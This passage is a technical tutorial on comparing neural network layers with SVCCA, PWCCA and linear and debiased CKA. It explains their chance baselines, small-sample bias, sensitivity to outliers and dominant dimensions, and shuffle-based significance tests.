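Zhao and colleagues used this method in their study of domains, with the 99% cut-off and the plain average. Other researchers average the squared correlations, and *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023), a survey of similarity measures, lists both averages as standard. Correlations of 1 and 0.5 average 0.75, but their squares average 0.625, so scores from the two versions aren't comparable.

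Because SVCCA divides by the smaller number of directions, the score is 1 if the specialist keeps 50 directions and the generalist keeps those same 50 plus 150 others. This is useful for checking whether the generalist contains something like the specialist, but the score doesn't show that three-quarters of the generalist's kept directions have no counterpart. Raghu and colleagues use a similar example to argue that the SVD step separates a layer with 150 extra useful directions from one with 150 directions of noise. The number of directions kept differs between the two layers, but the final average is 1 in both cases. A study should therefore report $k_Y$ and $k_Z$ along with the score.

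### Why the method drops directions first

CCA rescales all directions to the same variance before comparing them. Without step 3, a direction that is almost all noise would count as much as the one with the most variance. Kornblith and colleagues add that CCA becomes sensitive to small perturbations when a matrix has both very large and very small singular values.

Raghu and colleagues tested how many directions a network needs to maintain its accuracy. They trained two convolutional networks from different starting weights on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and applied SVCCA to corresponding layers. They then restricted a layer's output to its top SVCCA directions, without retraining. For a layer of 512 neurons, the first 25 directions gave nearly the same accuracy as all 512. Reaching that accuracy with randomly chosen neurons, or with the most active ones, took far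 more dimensions. The directions were also spread across many neurons. When the researchers allowed only 100 neurons to represent the top directions, the network was less accurate than with the first 20 directions intact.

This experiment changed the network and measured its output, so it gives stronger evidence that a small subspace can be enough than a similarity score does. It doesn't show that 99% is the right cut-off, because the researchers ranked the directions after the CCA step. A classifier with ten classes may also need far fewer directions than a language model with a vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens.

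### What the score ignores

Multiplying either matrix on the right by an invertible matrix $A$ doesn't change the canonical correlations. This multiplication can rotate the hidden states, stretch them or mix the neurons together. Every column of $YA$ is a linear combination of the columns of $Y$, and multiplying by $A^{-1}$ recovers the original columns, so the columns of $Y$ and $YA$ span the same subspace.

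This invariance makes sense when the next layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix $W$. Replacing $Y$ with $YA$ and $W$ with $A^{-1}W$ then leaves the result unchanged, so the two networks compute the same thing and a measure arguably shouldn't distinguish them. The argument is weaker for a transformer, because the normalisation between layers depends on the size of each vector, and a stretch changes that size.

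Kornblith and colleagues object that ignoring scale discards information. Networks trained from different starting weights have similar high-variance directions, and gradient descent, the standard training method, tends to learn along such directions first. A measure that ignores scale gives the same score to two networks that agree only in their highest-variance directions as to two that agree only in their lowest-variance ones.

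SVCCA uses scale to choose which directions to keep, then ignores it when comparing them. Rotating a matrix or multiplying it all by one number never changes the score. Stretching some directions more than others leaves the score unchanged only if step 3 still selects the same subspace. Raghu and colleagues saw this effect with batch normalisation, which rescales each neuron separately. CCA alone would treat the layers before and after normalisation as identical, but their SVCCA similarity was slightly below 1 because the rescaling changed which directions made up 99% of the variance. The learned weights in a language model's normalisation steps can have the same effect, so extracting states before normalisation in one model and after it in another could lower the score.

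Canonical correlations detect only linear relationships. If one model represents a quantity $x$ whose distribution is symmetric around zero and the other represents $x^2$, the correlation between them is 0, even though the first determines the second.

### How the cut-off can change the score

A small change in variance can move a direction across the 99% threshold and greatly change the score. Suppose the generalist and the specialist each have two uncorrelated features. The first feature is identical in both models. The second has variance 1 in each model and is unrelated to anything in the other model.

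If the shared feature has variance 25, it accounts for $25/26 = 96.2\%$ of the total. That is below 99%, so SVCCA keeps both directions from each model. The canonical correlations are 1 and 0, and the score is their mean, 0.5. If the shared feature has variance 100, it accounts for $100/101 = 99.01\%$ of the total. SVCCA then keeps only one direction from each model, the only canonical correlation is 1, and the score is 1.

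The models share one of two features in both cases, but the score doubles because the cut-off removed the features on which they differ. The score jumps at variance 99 and is constant on either side. In a layer profile, a jump like this could easily be mistaken for the point where the generalist begins to resemble the specialist.

The same problem can arise when a few tokens have very large hidden states. One direction may account for more than 99% of the variance, and SVCCA would compare the two models on that direction alone. Leaving out the first token and plotting the number of kept directions under the layer profile both help. If similarity jumps where that number falls sharply, the researcher should repeat the comparison with other cut-offs, such as 95% and 99.9%, or keep the same number of directions at every layer.

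Implementations may also differ over what the 99% refers to. The main text of Raghu and colleagues' paper says 99% of the variance, but the formula in the appendix sums the singular values instead of their squares. Singular values are proportional to standard deviations, so in the example the shared feature's share would be $5/6 = 83\%$ in the first case and $10/11 = 91\%$ in the second. SVCCA would keep both directions each time and give 0.5. The score would jump only when the shared feature's standard deviation reached 99 (a variance of 9,801). If a paper reports "99%" without the formula, readers can't tell which version it used.

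### The score for unrelated models

CCA searches for the combinations that correlate best, so it finds some correlation even in pure noise. The amount depends on the number of dimensions relative to the number of inputs.

Suppose $Y$ and $Z$ are independent random noise with $p$ dimensions each. Centring makes every column sum to zero, so all the columns lie in a space of $n-1$ dimensions. A unit vector from the generalist's subspace points in a random direction relative to the specialist's subspace. On average, its squared length of 1 is divided equally among the $n-1$ perpendicular axes of the whole space. The specialist's subspace covers $p$ of these axes, so the vector's projection onto it has an expected squared length of $p/(n-1)$.

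To get from one vector to the canonical correlations, let $P_Y$ and $P_Z$ be the matrices that project a vector onto each subspace. Bykhovskaya and Gorin show that the squared canonical correlations are the eigenvalues of $P_Y P_Z$, so their sum is the trace of that matrix. The generalist's subspace has $p$ perpendicular unit vectors, each of which contributes $p/(n-1)$ on average:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_i \rho_i^2\Big] = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{tr}(P_Y P_Z)\big] = p \cdot \frac{p}{n-1}.$$

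Dividing by the $p$ correlations gives

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\frac{1}{p}\sum_i \rho_i^2\Big] = \frac{p}{n-1}.$$

If the two matrices have different numbers of dimensions, the larger number takes the place of $p$ in the last formula.

With $p = 500$ and $n = 1001$, the mean squared correlation between unrelated models is 0.5. SVCCA averages the correlations without squaring them, which gives about 0.64, because the angles between the two subspaces are spread almost evenly between 0° and 90° and the average cosine over that range is $2/\pi$. A researcher who didn't know this might take 0.64 as evidence of substantial similarity.

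Once $p$ reaches $n-1$, both subspaces fill the space and every correlation is 1, whatever the models have learned. Some perfect correlations appear before that, because two subspaces of $p$ dimensions must share at least $2p-(n-1)$ dimensions when that number is positive. For plain CCA on two BERT-sized layers with 768 dimensions and 1,000 inputs, at least 537 correlations would be exactly 1. Layers as wide as Llama 2's, with 4,096 dimensions, would get a perfect score on 2,500 inputs. SVCCA avoids this only as far as its cut-off reduces the number of dimensions.

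*Introduction*, a tutorial notebook by the developers of SVCCA, measures the effect on simulated data. Two sets of 500 random neurons had an average canonical correlation of 0.19 over 10,000 data points. The formula predicts a mean squared correlation of 0.05, so the plain average can't exceed the square root of that, 0.22. The notebook recommends at least a few times as many data points as neurons, and ideally five to ten times. Even with ten times as many, unrelated data still scores about 0.27, so a researcher also needs to calculate a baseline.

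That baseline can change from layer to layer. Suppose a researcher uses 2,500 reviews, and both models keep 50 directions at layer 3 and 400 at layer 10. The expected SVCCA for random data is about 0.12 at layer 3 and 0.35 at layer 10. Measured SVCCA could therefore rise by more than 0.2 between these layers without any increase in real similarity. Rows from the same document are not independent, which can raise the baseline further.

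### Weighting the correlations by importance

Morcos, Raghu and Bengio (2018), in *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation*, proposed projection-weighted CCA (PWCCA) as an alternative to a sharp cut-off. It averages the canonical correlations but gives more weight to those that account for more of a layer's activity. Let $h_i$ be the generalist's combination of neurons in the $i$th canonical pair, scaled to length 1, and let $y_j$ be the $j$th column of its centred matrix. Then

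$$\alpha_i = \sum_j |\langle h_i, y_j\rangle|, \qquad \mathrm{PWCCA}(Y,Z) = \frac{\sum_i \alpha_i \rho_i}{\sum_i \alpha_i}.$$

The dot product $\langle h_i, y_j\rangle$ is large when neuron $j$ varies strongly along $h_i$, so a combination that many active neurons contribute to gets a high weight.

Morcos and colleagues argued for weighting after comparing layers during training with their final states, in image classifiers and recurrent language models. Many of the canonical correlations were still changing after performance had levelled off. The 100 directions that settled earliest then stayed stable, while the 100 that had settled least soon lost their correlation with the layer. They concluded that the unstable directions are probably noise, and that a plain average underestimates similarity by including them. This is plausible, but they didn't remove the unstable directions from the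 networks to check that performance stayed the same.

Another test compared the methods on simulated data with a known answer. It used two matrices with 200 simulated neurons and 2,000 data points, in which between 20 and 199 dimensions contained a shared signal and the rest contained separate noise. As the number of signal dimensions fell, the plain CCA average fell sharply, SVCCA did better, and PWCCA stayed closest to the truth. However, the noise was designed to be weaker than the signal, which favours methods that give little weight to low-variance directions. If a specialist model stores a rare legal distinction in such a direction, PWCCA will largely ignore it.

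PWCCA removes the jump in the earlier two-feature example. It weights the shared feature in proportion to its standard deviation and the unrelated feature in proportion to 1, so at variance 100 the score is $10/(10+1) = 0.91$.

| Variance of shared feature | Share of total variance | Directions SVCCA keeps | SVCCA | PWCCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 96.2% | 2 | 0.50 | 0.83 |
| 98 | 98.99% | 2 | 0.50 | 0.91 |
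| 100 | 99.01% | 1 | 1.00 | 0.91 |

PWCCA takes its weights from only one of the two models, so comparing the generalist with the specialist can give a different score from the reverse comparison. Kornblith and colleagues dealt with this by adding the scores from both directions. They also note that rotating the hidden states can change the PWCCA score, because the weights depend on individual neurons. Squaring the dot products and the correlations fixes this, and turns the measure into the share of one model's variance that a linear regression on the other can predict.

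Weighting doesn't lower the chance level either. *Introduction* applies several versions of CCA to the second hidden layers of two networks trained on the MNIST handwritten digits, and to random data of the same size. Each layer has 500 neurons, and the test set has 10,000 images.

| Method | Two trained networks | Random data |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all 500 correlations | 0.41 | 0.19 |
| Average of the 20 highest correlations | 0.96 | 0.41 |
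| SVCCA with 20 directions | 0.73 | 0.04 |
| PWCCA | 0.72 | 0.19 |

The same two layers score from 0.41 to 0.96 depending on the method, so an SVCCA or PWCCA score means little without its baseline. SVCCA has the widest gap between trained networks and random data, largely because it compares only 20 dimensions. But the notebook's developers picked 20 after inspecting the singular values, and the standard rule of keeping enough dimensions to explain 99% of the variance could have kept many more.

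Dropping directions was less helpful in a test on transformers. Kornblith and colleagues trained ten translation models from different starting weights and used each measure to match the 12 sublayers of one model's encoder to those of another. Random guessing would be correct about 8% of the time. On hidden states taken after the residual connection, the plain CCA average matched sublayers correctly 90.9% of the time, PWCCA 87.0% and SVCCA 75.9%. PWCCA did better than plain CCA at the other three points in the sublayer, while SVCCA did worse than both at all four. The test used 75,804 tokens, so chance correlations were much less of a problem than they would be with a few thousand reviews.

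## Measuring similarity with CKA

To compute centred kernel alignment (CKA), a researcher tabulates how similar each pair of inputs is in the generalist, does the same for the specialist, and measures how closely the two tables match. If both models give two eviction rulings similar hidden states and a patent case a very different one, the tables match on those three cases, even if the models use different neurons. Unlike SVCCA, CKA does not require searching for matching directions or choosing a cut-off.

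### From Gram matrices to a score

As before, $Y$ and $Z$ are the generalist's and the specialist's representation matrices at one layer, with $n$ matching rows. Kornblith and colleagues define the CKA score in four steps.

1. Build the Gram matrices $K = YY^\top$ and $L = ZZ^\top$. The entry $K_{ij}$ is the dot product of the generalist's hidden states for inputs $i$ and $j$. Both matrices are $n \times n$, whatever the models' widths.

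2. Centre them. With $H = I - \frac{1}{n}\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^\top$, the centred matrices are $HKH$ and $HLH$. This has the same effect as subtracting each column's mean from $Y$ and $Z$. Without centring, a large constant vector in every hidden state would add the same large number to every entry, and any two models with such a constant would look alike.

3. Take the inner product, by multiplying matching entries of the two centred matrices and adding up the results. Dividing by $(n-1)^2$ gives the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), which statisticians introduced in 2005 to test whether two sets of variables are independent:
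$$\mathrm{HSIC}(K,L) = \frac{1}{(n-1)^2}\,\mathrm{tr}(KHLH).$$

4. Normalise, so that the overall size of the hidden states doesn't matter:
$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\mathrm{HSIC}(K,L)}{\mathrm{HSIC}(K,K)^{1/2}\;\mathrm{HSIC}(L,L)^{1/2}}.$$

Doubling every hidden state in the specialist multiplies the top and bottom of this fraction by four, so the score stays the same. CKA is the cosine of the angle between the two centred tables when each is written out as one long vector.

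Linear CKA, the version used in most studies of language models, measures similarity between inputs with dot products. CKA can instead use the radial basis function (RBF) kernel, $\exp(-\lVert y_i - y_j\rVert^2 / 2\sigma^2)$, which is 1 for identical states and falls towards 0 as they move apart. A small $\sigma$ makes the score depend mostly on close neighbours. Kornblith and colleagues set $\sigma$ to a fraction of the median distance between inputs.

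### How CKA weights directions

For centred matrices, the sum of products between the two tables equals a sum over pairs of neurons, $\mathrm{tr}(YY^\top ZZ^\top) = \lVert Y^\top Z\rVert_F^2$, where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F^2$ adds up the squares of all entries. Linear CKA is therefore also

$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\lVert Y^\top Z\rVert_F^2}{\lVert Y^\top Y\rVert_F\,\lVert Z^\top Z\rVert_F}.$$

This form saves a lot of memory when there are many rows. With 250,000 tokens, a Gram matrix has 62.5 billion entries and takes 250 gigabytes at four bytes each, while $Y^\top Z$ for two BERT-sized layers has fewer than 600,000 entries.

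It also makes the difference from CCA visible. Let $u_i$ and $v_j$ be the unit vectors that give the inputs' positions along each model's principal directions, and let $\lambda_i$ and $\mu_j$ be the squared singular values, which are proportional to the variances. If both models have $p$ directions, then

$$\text{mean squared CCA} = \frac{\sum_{i,j}\langle u_i, v_j\rangle^2}{p}, \qquad \mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\sum_{i,j}\lambda_i\mu_j\langle u_i, v_j\rangle^2}{\sqrt{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}\sqrt{\sum_j\mu_j^2}}.$$

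CCA and CKA both add up the same squared overlaps between directions in the two models. CCA weights all the overlaps equally, while CKA multiplies each one by the variances of its two directions. If both directions have ten times the variance, their overlap gets a hundred times the weight.

Suppose four inputs have the hidden states $(1,0)$, $(-1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(0,-1)$ in the generalist, and the specialist triples the first feature, giving $(3,0)$, $(-3,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(0,-1)$. The columns already have mean zero, and the products are

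$$Y^\top Z = \begin{pmatrix} 6 & 0 \\ 0 & 2\end{pmatrix}, \quad Y^\top Y = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 2\end{pmatrix}, \quad Z^\top Z = \begin{pmatrix} 18 & 0 \\ 0 & 2\end{pmatrix}.$$

The numerator is $36 + 4 = 40$, and the denominator is $\sqrt{8} \times \sqrt{328} = 2.828 \times 18.111$, so linear CKA is 0.78. CCA gives 1, because each model's features are still linear combinations of the other's. CKA's lower score is appropriate if the tripling means that the specialist relies more on the first feature. But if the next layer divides that feature by three, the models do the same computation, and CCA's score of 1 is the better measure.

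The weighting can also make a large difference nearly disappear. In the earlier example of a cut-off, the two models shared one feature of variance 25, and each had a second feature of variance 1 that was unrelated to anything in the other. SVCCA gave 0.5. For CKA, the only non-zero covariance between the models is 25, so the score is

$$\frac{25^2}{25^2 + 1^2} = 0.998.$$

The score does not jump here as the variance changes, but it is almost perfect even though half of each model's features have no counterpart in the other. Like PWCCA, CKA can therefore miss a distinction that a model stores in a low-variance direction.

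Kornblith and colleagues defend the weighting with evidence from image classifiers. In the penultimate layer, separately trained networks shared about ten high-variance dimensions, and the data set had ten classes. They also used CKA to detect when a network has more layers than it needs. In one network with eight times the usual number of layers, more than half of the layers were very similar to the last one, and the accuracy of classifiers trained on each layer's representations stopped improving before the network's halfway point. High-variance directions clearly matter for separating ten kinds of photograph, but this is weaker evidence for using the weighting on a language model, which has to preserve many distinctions at once.

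### Why scores crowd near 1

Linear CKA hardly changes when the hidden states change a little. *AttnDiff* (2026), a method for detecting whether one language model derives from another, includes a simple bound. If $\varepsilon$ is the size of the change in the centred Gram matrix relative to the matrix itself, then

$$1 - \mathrm{CKA} \le 2\varepsilon^2.$$

A 10% change in the table of similarities can lower CKA by at most 0.02. *The System Prompt Illusion* derives a similar result and uses it to justify CKA as a measure of how strongly an instruction disturbs a model. It also warns that two prompts with the same CKA may change the hidden states in different ways.

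CKA's bounded range matters most when comparing models fine-tuned from the same checkpoint, whose scores often lie between 0.9 and 1. A fall from 0.99 to 0.96 doubles the distance between the normalised Gram matrices, $\sqrt{2(1-\mathrm{CKA})}$, from 0.14 to 0.28, but looks small on a CKA axis from 0 to 1. Plotting this distance alongside CKA makes it easier to see where two closely related models start to diverge.

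### Too few inputs raise the score

*Layer by Layer* prefers CKA to SVCCA because CKA "has shown robust results when the data sample is smaller", and cites Kornblith and colleagues for this. They proved only that CKA, unlike CCA, can still distinguish models when their layers have more dimensions than there are inputs. Their proof doesn't show that CKA gives unrelated models a score near 0.

Suppose $Y$ and $Z$ contain independent Gaussian noise with $p$ dimensions each and variance 1. The numerator, $\lVert Y^\top Z\rVert_F^2$, adds up $p^2$ squared dot products between a column of $Y$ and a column of $Z$. Each dot product is a sum of about $n$ terms with mean 0 and variance 1, so its square averages about $n$, and the numerator averages about $p^2n$. The denominator is close to $\lVert Y^\top Y\rVert_F^2$. Its $p$ diagonal entries are each about $n$, so their squares add up to $pn^2$, and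 the off-diagonal entries add about $p^2n$, just as in the numerator. This gives

$$\mathrm{CKA} \approx \frac{p^2 n}{p n^2 + p^2 n} = \frac{p}{p+n}.$$

For Llama 2's 4,096 dimensions and 500 inputs, two models with nothing in common would score 0.89.

Real hidden states are not evenly spread noise. Their dimensions are correlated, and a few directions usually hold most of the variance. The number that matters is the effective dimension,

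$$D = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2},$$

where the $\lambda_i$ are now the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix. It equals $p$ if all directions have the same variance and is close to 1 if a single direction dominates. Replacing $p$ with $D$ gives the approximate score for unrelated models whose rows are independent.

| Effective dimension | 100 inputs | 500 inputs | 2,500 inputs | 25,000 inputs |
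|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.004 | 0.0004 |
| 50 | 0.33 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.002 |
| 500 | 0.83 | 0.50 | 0.17 | 0.02 |
| 4,096 | 0.98 | 0.89 | 0.62 | 0.14 |

So CKA is reliable with few inputs only if the effective dimension is much smaller than the number of inputs. *Layer by Layer* plots how many directions hold 99% of the variance in each layer, but this count isn't enough to tell whether the effective dimension is small. For example, if one direction holds 90% of the variance and 400 others share the rest equally, it takes 361 directions to reach 99%, but the effective dimension is only 1.2.

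The bias affects partly similar models too. If two models with the same effective dimension would score $c$ on unlimited data, they score about

$$\frac{nc + D}{n + D}$$

on $n$ inputs. With $D = n = 500$, true scores of 0.2 and 0.6 become 0.6 and 0.8. The bias raises the whole layer profile and also halves its range, so real differences between layers look smaller. If the effective dimension changes with depth, the bias changes with it and can create a slope of its own.

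Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, showed that this can happen. They first compared a fixed random matrix of 1,024 inputs and 1,024 features with other random matrices with between 10 and 250,000 features. CKA between these unrelated matrices rose with the number of features. An approximation they cite predicts a rise from 0.07 to 0.71. They then compared two image classifiers with people's brain responses to the same pictures, using 720 images for the brain scans. CKA between the responses and the classifiers rose over the layers, but it also rose after the researchers shuffled the responses so that these no longer matched the pictures. A researcher who plotted only the unshuffled profile could have mistaken the rise for an effect of depth.

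Small samples can also inflate CKA scores for language models. *Convergence Without Understanding*, which uses plain linear CKA, reports a score of 0.912 on the five problems that all its models solved, and gives the small sample as a likely reason. Unrelated models with an effective dimension of 50 would score 0.91 on five inputs. The paper also reports that models with random weights were more similar to each other (0.864) than trained ones (0.612), and attributes much of the similarity to architecture. That may be true, but noise spread evenly over 2,000 dimensions would score 0.71 on 800 inputs and 0.91 on 200, so small-sample bias could account for a good part of the untrained models' score.

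### Removing the bias

The inflation comes from the diagonals of the Gram matrices. Each diagonal entry compares an input with itself, so it is positive in every model. Products of diagonal entries therefore always add to HSIC, while products for pairs of different inputs mostly cancel if the models are unrelated.

Song and colleagues derived an estimator of HSIC that leaves out the diagonals and adjusts the centring to match. Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2026), in *Centered Kernel Distance*, write it as

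$$\mathrm{HSIC}_1(K,L) = \frac{1}{n(n-3)}\left[\mathrm{tr}(\tilde K\tilde L) + \frac{(\mathbf{1}^\top\tilde K\mathbf{1})(\mathbf{1}^\top\tilde L\mathbf{1})}{(n-1)(n-2)} - \frac{2}{n-2}\,\mathbf{1}^\top\tilde K\tilde L\mathbf{1}\right],$$

where $\tilde K$ and $\tilde L$ are the uncentred Gram matrices with zeros on the diagonal. Debiased CKA uses $\mathrm{HSIC}_1$ in place of HSIC in all three parts of the formula. The result can range from −1 to 1, and small negative scores are normal for unrelated models.

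In Murphy and colleagues' experiments, debiased CKA was about 0 for random and shuffled data. It was positive only for correctly matched brain scans, and it recovered a known pattern in which early visual areas resemble early layers and later areas resemble later layers. *Hidden Activations are not Enough I* (2026) reports a debiased CKA of at most 0.00054 in a similar shuffled control with 25,000 inputs and layers of 1,024 and 2,048 dimensions.

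Debiased CKA is right on average over many samples, but it can be far off on a single small one. On the four inputs from the earlier example, it is exactly 1, while plain CKA is 0.78.

The CKA estimate also remains slightly biased, because it is a ratio of $\mathrm{HSIC}_1$ estimates, and a ratio of unbiased estimates generally isn't unbiased. Xiong and colleagues prove that no unbiased estimator of CKA exists. *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features* (2025) adds a second correction, for recordings that include only some of a system's neurons. This is important in neuroscience, where electrodes reach a small fraction of the cells in a brain area. For a language model, the researcher has every dimension of the hidden state, so correcting for the sample of inputs is normally enough.

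Xiong and colleagues study a related measure that does have an unbiased estimator. The squared centred kernel distance is

$$\mathrm{CKD}^2 = \mathrm{HSIC}(K,K) + \mathrm{HSIC}(L,L) - 2\,\mathrm{HSIC}(K,L),$$

with each Gram matrix divided by the number of neurons. They show that its estimation error shrinks as the numbers of inputs and neurons grow, at a rate that doesn't depend on how complex the inputs are. But the distance depends on scale. If hidden states get larger with depth, as they often do in a residual stream, the distance between two models can grow even when the arrangement of the inputs stays the same. It is therefore a poor replacement for CKA in a layer profile unless the researcher first normalises the states, and Xiong and colleagues say that they are not recommending it over other measures in general.

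If the Gram matrices don't fit in memory, a researcher can split the inputs into batches $b$ and combine them:

$$\mathrm{CKA}_{\text{minibatch}} = \frac{\sum_b \mathrm{HSIC}_1(K_b,L_b)}{\sqrt{\sum_b \mathrm{HSIC}_1(K_b,K_b)\,\sum_b \mathrm{HSIC}_1(L_b,L_b)}}.$$

Computing CKA in batches requires the unbiased estimator. Averaging plain CKA over batches of 256 inputs leaves the same bias as a single 256-input sample, no matter how many batches are used. At an effective dimension of 500, unrelated models would score about 0.66. The researcher should also shuffle the inputs before splitting them into batches, because the formula only compares inputs within the same batch.

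### When a few inputs decide the score

In *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022) found that CKA can change sharply when a subset of the inputs moves, and that researchers can often change the score without substantially changing what a network does.

A single outlier can sharply lower linear CKA. Suppose a model represents 1,000 inputs in 50 dimensions of equal variance, and a second model represents all but one of them identically. If the remaining input's representation moves by ten times the typical length of a hidden state, CKA falls from 1 to a little under 0.8. If it moves by a hundred times that length, CKA falls to about 0.02. This happens because the outlier's squared length enters the Gram matrix, and the normalisation squares it again. Debiasing removes the largest of the resulting terms, but the score in the second case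 is still only about 0.2.

The shift needed to lower CKA is much smaller when a large group of inputs moves together. If half of the inputs, chosen at random, shift together by one typical length, CKA drops to 0.47, even though the inputs within each half keep exactly the same arrangement. Something similar could happen in a language model if the generalist adds a shared component to its representations of all inputs with a particular instruction format and the specialist doesn't.

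Groups within the data can also raise the CKA score. *Layer by Layer* used ten instruction templates for each data set and took the last token's hidden state. If that state depends strongly on the template, two models that both separate the templates will score high even if they arrange the examples within each template differently. Computing CKA within each template would reveal this. Kornblith and colleagues did a similar check on photographs and found that CKA within each class was close to CKA over all classes.

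*From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) trained language models to have low CKA with each other, to try to make them solve the task in different ways. The CKA between their hidden states fell, but their outputs and the gradients of their prediction loss stayed very similar. Models can therefore have a low CKA score and still behave in nearly the same way. Ordinary generalists and specialists aren't trained to change their CKA, so this result doesn't show how often low scores mislead in practice.

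Unrelated variation can have the same effect. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) analyses two representations that are identical except for strong noise in one. If the shared part has $k$ dimensions and there are $P$ inputs, CKA falls to the order of $\sqrt{k/P}$ or less. For ten shared dimensions and 1,000 inputs, that is around 0.1. A generalist could therefore represent everything the specialist does and still score low if it also has a lot of unrelated high-variance activity.

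### When a few dimensions decide the score

In many language models, a few dimensions of the hidden state have far larger values than the rest. Because CKA weights directions by their variance in both models, these dimensions can easily dominate the score. For example, if one dimension in a 4,096-dimensional layer has eight times the standard deviation of each of the others in both models, its variance is 64 times as large and its weight is $64^2 = 4{,}096$ times as large. It then has about as much weight as all the others combined, though it accounts for only 1.5% of the variance.

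Dominant dimensions tend to raise CKA between models from the same parent, because both models inherit them, but they can lower it between models from different developers. Cárdenas Piepereit compared Qwen2-0.5B with the encoder of FLAN-T5 and found that CKA in the middle layers was between 0.013 and 0.015. When he gave both models random weights, it was 0.81 to 0.82. He attributes the trained models' lower CKA to a small number of dimensions with very large values.

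The small-sample bias suggests that the high score needs explaining as much as the low one. His test set had at most 48 words. On 48 inputs, unrelated states with an effective dimension of 210 would score 0.81, while those dominated by a single direction would score about 0.02. Training could therefore have caused the reversal just by concentrating the variance in fewer directions, even if the untrained models had nothing in common. He had already left the first token out of the averages, so that precaution alone isn't enough.

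Plotting each model's effective dimension below the layer profile is an easy way to detect the problem. If the effective dimension falls to 2 or 3 at some layer, the score there reflects two or three directions. The researcher can then rescale every dimension to variance 1, or remove the few with the largest variance, and recompute the profile. Rescaling makes the score depend on individual neurons, so rotating a model's activations can change it. This is acceptable for models fine-tuned from one parent, whose neurons still roughly correspond, but not for models with different starting weights.

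Scaling each centred hidden state to length 1 limits the influence of any single outlying input. The RBF kernel does too, because an input far from all the others has a similarity near 0 with each of them instead of a large dot product. But a narrow kernel needs more data. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) found that linear CKA between image models was stable across samples of 10,000 images, while RBF CKA with $\sigma = 0.2$ still varied slightly more with 30,000.

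A researcher can also compare neighbours instead of distances. Mutual nearest-neighbour overlap is the share of each input's $k$ closest neighbours that are the same in both models. In Cárdenas Piepereit's comparison, it was 0.18 to 0.30 for the trained models and 0.05 to 0.06 for the untrained ones, the expected order if training creates similarity. *RL's Razor* (2025) uses a hybrid called CKNNA, which computes CKA only over pairs of inputs that are close neighbours in both models. If one dimension is huge for every input, though, it also determines which neighbours are nearest, and neither the RBF kernel nor neighbour overlap removes its influence.

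Neighbour overlap and CKA can differ without either being wrong. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) proves that stretching some distances between inputs more than others can lower the CKA between two models, even if both rank all the distances in the same order. If CKA between a generalist and a specialist drops at layer 20 while neighbour overlap stays level, the models probably still group the same inputs together but space the groups differently.

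### Choosing between SVCCA and CKA

CKA became popular largely because Kornblith and colleagues ran the same layer-matching test on image classifiers and translation models. Linear CKA almost always matched the classifiers' layers correctly, while SVCCA almost always got them wrong. The methods ranked very differently on the translation models' encoders.

| Measure | Correct matches, image classifiers | Correct matches, transformers (after the residual connection) |
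|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 99.3% | 73.6% |
| RBF CKA ($\sigma$ = 0.4 of the median distance) | 99.1% | 98.1% |
| Plain CCA average | 1.4% | 90.9% |
| SVCCA | 9.9% | 75.9% |
| PWCCA | 11.1% | 87.0% |

Linear CKA did worse than plain CCA at three of the four points in the transformer sublayer, including the residual stream, which most layer profiles use. The transformer test used plenty of data, which favoured CCA. Even so, the results for image classifiers are not a good reason to prefer linear CKA for language models, and RBF CKA is underused.

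SVCCA is suited to testing whether the generalist contains the specialist's directions, including fairly weak ones. Keeping 400 directions requires 2,000 to 4,000 independent inputs, by the earlier rule of five to ten inputs per direction. Debiased CKA is better when inputs are scarcer, or when the question is whether the two models arrange the inputs similarly overall. The only advantage of plain CKA over the debiased version is convenience, though the two agree when the number of inputs is large enough.

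A claim about where specialisation arises should be based on both CKA and SVCCA. If CKA is high and SVCCA is low, the models probably share a few strong directions and differ on many weaker ones, as in the example with scores of 0.998 and 0.5. If SVCCA is high and CKA is low, the models may have the same features at different strengths, or a few extreme inputs or dimensions may be distorting CKA. Repeating the comparison without the most extreme inputs or dimensions will usually show which explanation is right. When both scores change at the same layer, the choice of measure is unlikely to be the cause, but there could still be a problem with the hidden states used for both, such as a poor choice of token.

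## Testing whether a layer profile is real

A score of 0.8 between a generalist and a specialist is evidence of specialisation only if pairs of less closely related models score lower on the same text at the same layer. A researcher needs a floor and a ceiling score for every layer, and scores between the generalist and specialists for other domains.

### The floor: shuffled rows

The researcher measures the floor by shuffling the rows of the specialist's matrix but not the generalist's, so that one model's hidden state for a review lines up with the other model's state for a different review. Whatever similarity remains is due to chance. Analytic chance levels depend on assumptions about how the hidden states vary, but shuffling uses the real hidden states, so it automatically accounts for each layer's effective dimension. It also takes little compute, because shuffling doesn't change SVCCA's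 kept directions or the denominator of CKA. The researcher computes these once and repeats only the last step.

*Not All Features Are Created Equal* reports linear CKA between layers 5 and 11 of the part of a robot-control model that generates movements. It was 0.79 with matching rows and 0.02 with shuffled ones. The shuffled score was higher in *PAIR* (2026), which compares a robot-control model's internal representations with recorded actions. With only 50 frames per task, linear CKA was 0.887 with the correct pairing and 0.148 after shuffling.

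Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, turn shuffling into a significance test. If $s$ is the real score and $s^{(1)}, \dots, s^{(K)}$ are the scores from $K$ shuffles, then

$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{k : s^{(k)} \ge s\}}{K+1}.$$

With 999 shuffles, the smallest possible $p$ is 0.001. The shuffled scores can also be used to compute a calibrated score, which is 0 if the real score is below a chosen percentile of the shuffled ones. Above that point, the score is rescaled so that perfect similarity stays at 1. This procedure works for any similarity measure, whereas debiased estimators correct only CKA.

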